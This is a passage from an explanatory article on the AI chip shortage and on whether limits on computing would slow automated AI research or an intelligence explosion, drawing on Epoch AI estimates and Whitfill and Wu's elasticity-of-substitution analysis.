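Chips also became scarce for companies that could buy them freely. Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch—and how will it affect chatbots?* describes developers who ran into usage limits and found third-party tools blocked. TSMC, which makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, said in January that it would spend up to $56 billion on new capacity in 2026, and its customers were still asking for more.

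Epoch AI estimated how much text the world's chips could produce if they all ran a model like Kimi K2.6. It counted the 3.4 million GB200 and GB300 chips that Nvidia had sold by the end of 2025, about 40% of the world's AI computing capacity. The estimate depends heavily on request length, because the chips have to process all the input and keep rereading stored data about it. An agent working on a large program may read 128,000 tokens to write 1,000.

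To estimate demand, Epoch AI looked at software engineers. Meta's employees each used the equivalent of about a million output tokens a day, and Apple reportedly let some engineers spend $300 a day on AI, enough for 25 million tokens from Kimi K2.6. At those rates, the roughly 14 million engineers who use AI every day would need between 200 million and 4 billion tokens per second.

Epoch AI estimates that supply grows 3.4-fold a year and demand about 10-fold. At those rates, demand would overtake supply after the following times:

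| Input tokens per 1,000 output tokens | Output tokens per second | Shortage at high demand | Shortage at low demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 20 billion | After 1.5 years | After 4.3 years |
| 25,000 | 6 billion | After 0.4 years | After 3.2 years |
| 128,000 | 0.5 billion | Already | After 0.8 years |

The uncertainty is even larger than the table suggests. The supply figures leave out more than half the world's computing capacity, but they also assume that companies use none of the counted chips for training or research. The demand figures cover only one profession. Still, a shortage looks much more likely for long agent tasks than for ordinary chatbot questions.

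### Number of users and best capability

A shortage like this mainly limits how many people can use the best models. Epoch AI expects large models to become more expensive, so companies will keep them for valuable work such as programming, and everyday users will switch to smaller ones. Those users may not notice a decline, because small models will soon match today's best models.

The shortage has much less effect on the hardest task a model can do for one well-funded user. OpenAI used 10,000 agents on the Navier–Stokes problem. At 100 tokens per second each, they would write a million tokens per second, which is 0.02% of the supply for medium-length requests in the table and 0.2% of the supply for the longest. A large company can easily run a search of that size, although there aren't enough chips to run one for every mathematician.

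The two limits are connected, though. Chips that a company is using to answer customers' questions can't train its next model at the same time, but the revenue from those customers pays for more chips. Reasoning models also give better answers when they can write more, so a user with a small token allowance gets a less capable system even with the same underlying model.

### Researchers and experiments

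Scarce chips could also slow the search for better methods. AI research needs labour to think of ideas and write code, and computing to test them. AI may soon make labour plentiful. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's figures for the share of its research and development work that AI does with only general oversight from people. That share rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August.

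They also estimate how many AI researchers one company could run. OpenAI has enough chips to generate about 10 trillion tokens a day, and a model uses roughly 500,000 tokens to do a day's worth of research. That would be enough for 20 million AI researchers, with a range from 2 million to 200 million. The estimate assumes that models have reached expert level and take as much compute to run as they do today. But if they all have to share the same chips for experiments, most may have little to do.

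Economists describe this kind of problem with the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. Let C be the computing available for experiments and L the amount of labour, both starting at 1. If they are equally important,

research effort = (½C^q + ½L^q)^(1/q), where q = 1 − 1/elasticity

Suppose AI multiplies labour by 100 while computing stays the same.

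| Elasticity | Research effort |
|---|---|
| 0 (labour is useless without more computing) | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.98 |
| 1 | 10 |
| 2.58 | 35 |

With an elasticity of 0.5, even unlimited labour would never raise research effort above 2, but there is no such ceiling if the elasticity is 1 or more.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity of substitution between labour and computing from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over that period computing became much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies used far more of it per employee. When wages rose by 1% relative to the price of computing, computing per employee rose by about 2.6%, which gives an elasticity of 2.58. Labour and computing would then be good substitutes.

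But researchers may need experiments close in size to the latest models, which keep growing. Suppose computing becomes ten times cheaper while the largest training run grows a hundredfold. A researcher's salary then buys ten times as much computing, but only a tenth as much of a full-size experiment. When Whitfill and Wu counted full-size experiments instead of raw computing, they estimated an elasticity of −0.10. Their model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean extra labour achieves nothing without extra experiments.

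The data can't show which version is right. There are only 27 yearly observations, and the employee counts include staff who do no research. Whitfill and Wu also had to assume, from a single report about OpenAI in 2024, that every company always used a third as much computing for research as for training. They warn that this assumption could badly distort the second estimate, because it fixes the number of full-size experiments in advance. The first estimate depends heavily on how the price of computing is calculated, and a different method lowered it from 2.58 to 0.89, below the threshold of 1.

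The difference matters greatly for forecasts of a software-only intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI without any new hardware. Whitfill and Wu show that if the elasticity is below 1, the explosion requires progress to keep accelerating even with fixed research effort, which they find fairly implausible. Chan and colleagues calculate that fully automated research could make progress ten times faster within about a year and a half, but they assume that a shortage of computing doesn't slow it. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) also omits limits on training and experiment computing from its model.

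### Whether small experiments are enough

The case for a hardware limit on research is stronger if many of the best methods help mainly at large scale, as the transformer did. Forethought points out that such methods are hard to discover on small machines. If a new method only slightly beats a carefully tuned old one in a small test, researchers may not notice or may decide it isn't worth pursuing. At a larger scale, even a crude version of the new method might do much better than the old one.

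Reasoning is a likely example of an idea that fails at small scale but works at larger scale. Reinforcement learning needs successes to reward, so a model that never solves a problem learns nothing from it. Epoch AI suggests that training a model as small as GPT-2 to reason would have been a waste of time, although the same idea was very valuable a few years later. Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, has described the reverse, where many ideas look good at small scale but fail at large scale.

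When companies test ideas at small scale, missing a good idea does more harm than briefly pursuing a bad one. Suppose a company tests 1,000 ideas at a thousandth of full size, then tests the best ten at a tenth of full size, using as much computing in total as two full-size runs. The second round catches most ideas that only looked good in small tests. But the company never retests the ideas that looked bad in the first round, so it misses any that would have worked at full size. More labour doesn't fix this unless researchers learn to predict from small tests which ideas will improve with scale.

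Experiments much smaller than a full training run can probably show which methods will work at scale. Gundlach and colleagues needed only small experiments to see that the transformer's lead over older networks grows with compute. Anyone who had compared how the two improved with scale, instead of looking at a single size, would have had good reason to try a larger transformer. DeepSeek similarly tested 8-bit training on models with 16 billion and about 230 billion parameters before using it for V3. Testing the larger model on a trillion tokens takes about 4% of the computing needed to train V3, which is much less than the final run but still a large amount.

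More efficient training does little to increase the number of full-size experiments a company can run. A method that halves the compute needed for every experiment also halves the compute needed to train a given model, and companies have usually used such savings to train more capable models. Each full-size experiment then takes as much compute as before. Better prediction from small tests would help, because a company that could learn as much from a run at a thousandth of full size as from one at a hundredth could run ten times as many.

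Some improvements may also need little scale. Epoch AI suggests that better practice problems for reinforcement learning could make models much more capable without larger training runs. Forethought notes that if larger computers make new kinds of methods possible, the computers companies already have may allow many that nobody has found yet. Companies could still look for these methods if their supply of chips stopped growing. Epoch AI's newsletter still leans toward strong computing bottlenecks but says they don't necessarily rule out an intelligence explosion, which seems a fair reading of weak evidence.

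### What companies could measure

A company could directly test how well research labor substitutes for computing, because it can copy AI agents at will. It could ask 100 agents to improve a training method with a fixed amount of computing for experiments, then repeat the task with 1,000 agents and the same computing, and a third time with 1,000 agents and ten times the computing. By the formula above, adding only agents would raise research effort 1.8-fold if the elasticity is 0.5, and 4.6-fold if it is 2.58. The third trial would show what a tenfold increase in research effort achieves, for comparison. The company should test every resulting method in a training run much larger than the experiments, so that methods that work only at small scale don't count as progress.

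Companies could also test a random sample of their rejected ideas at a larger scale to estimate how many good methods their small tests miss. If almost none of these ideas worked, small experiments would be a good guide, and abundant AI labour could make up for much of a chip shortage.

Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring AI companies to report how they divide research spending between people, experiments and running AI systems that do research. With several years of these figures, Whitfill and Wu could repeat their analysis without assuming a fixed share for research.

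A new capability that appeared first at a company with far fewer chips would be the most informative result for judging the export rules. Catching up a few months later is weaker evidence, because the follower may have learned from the leader's published methods or trained on its models' output.
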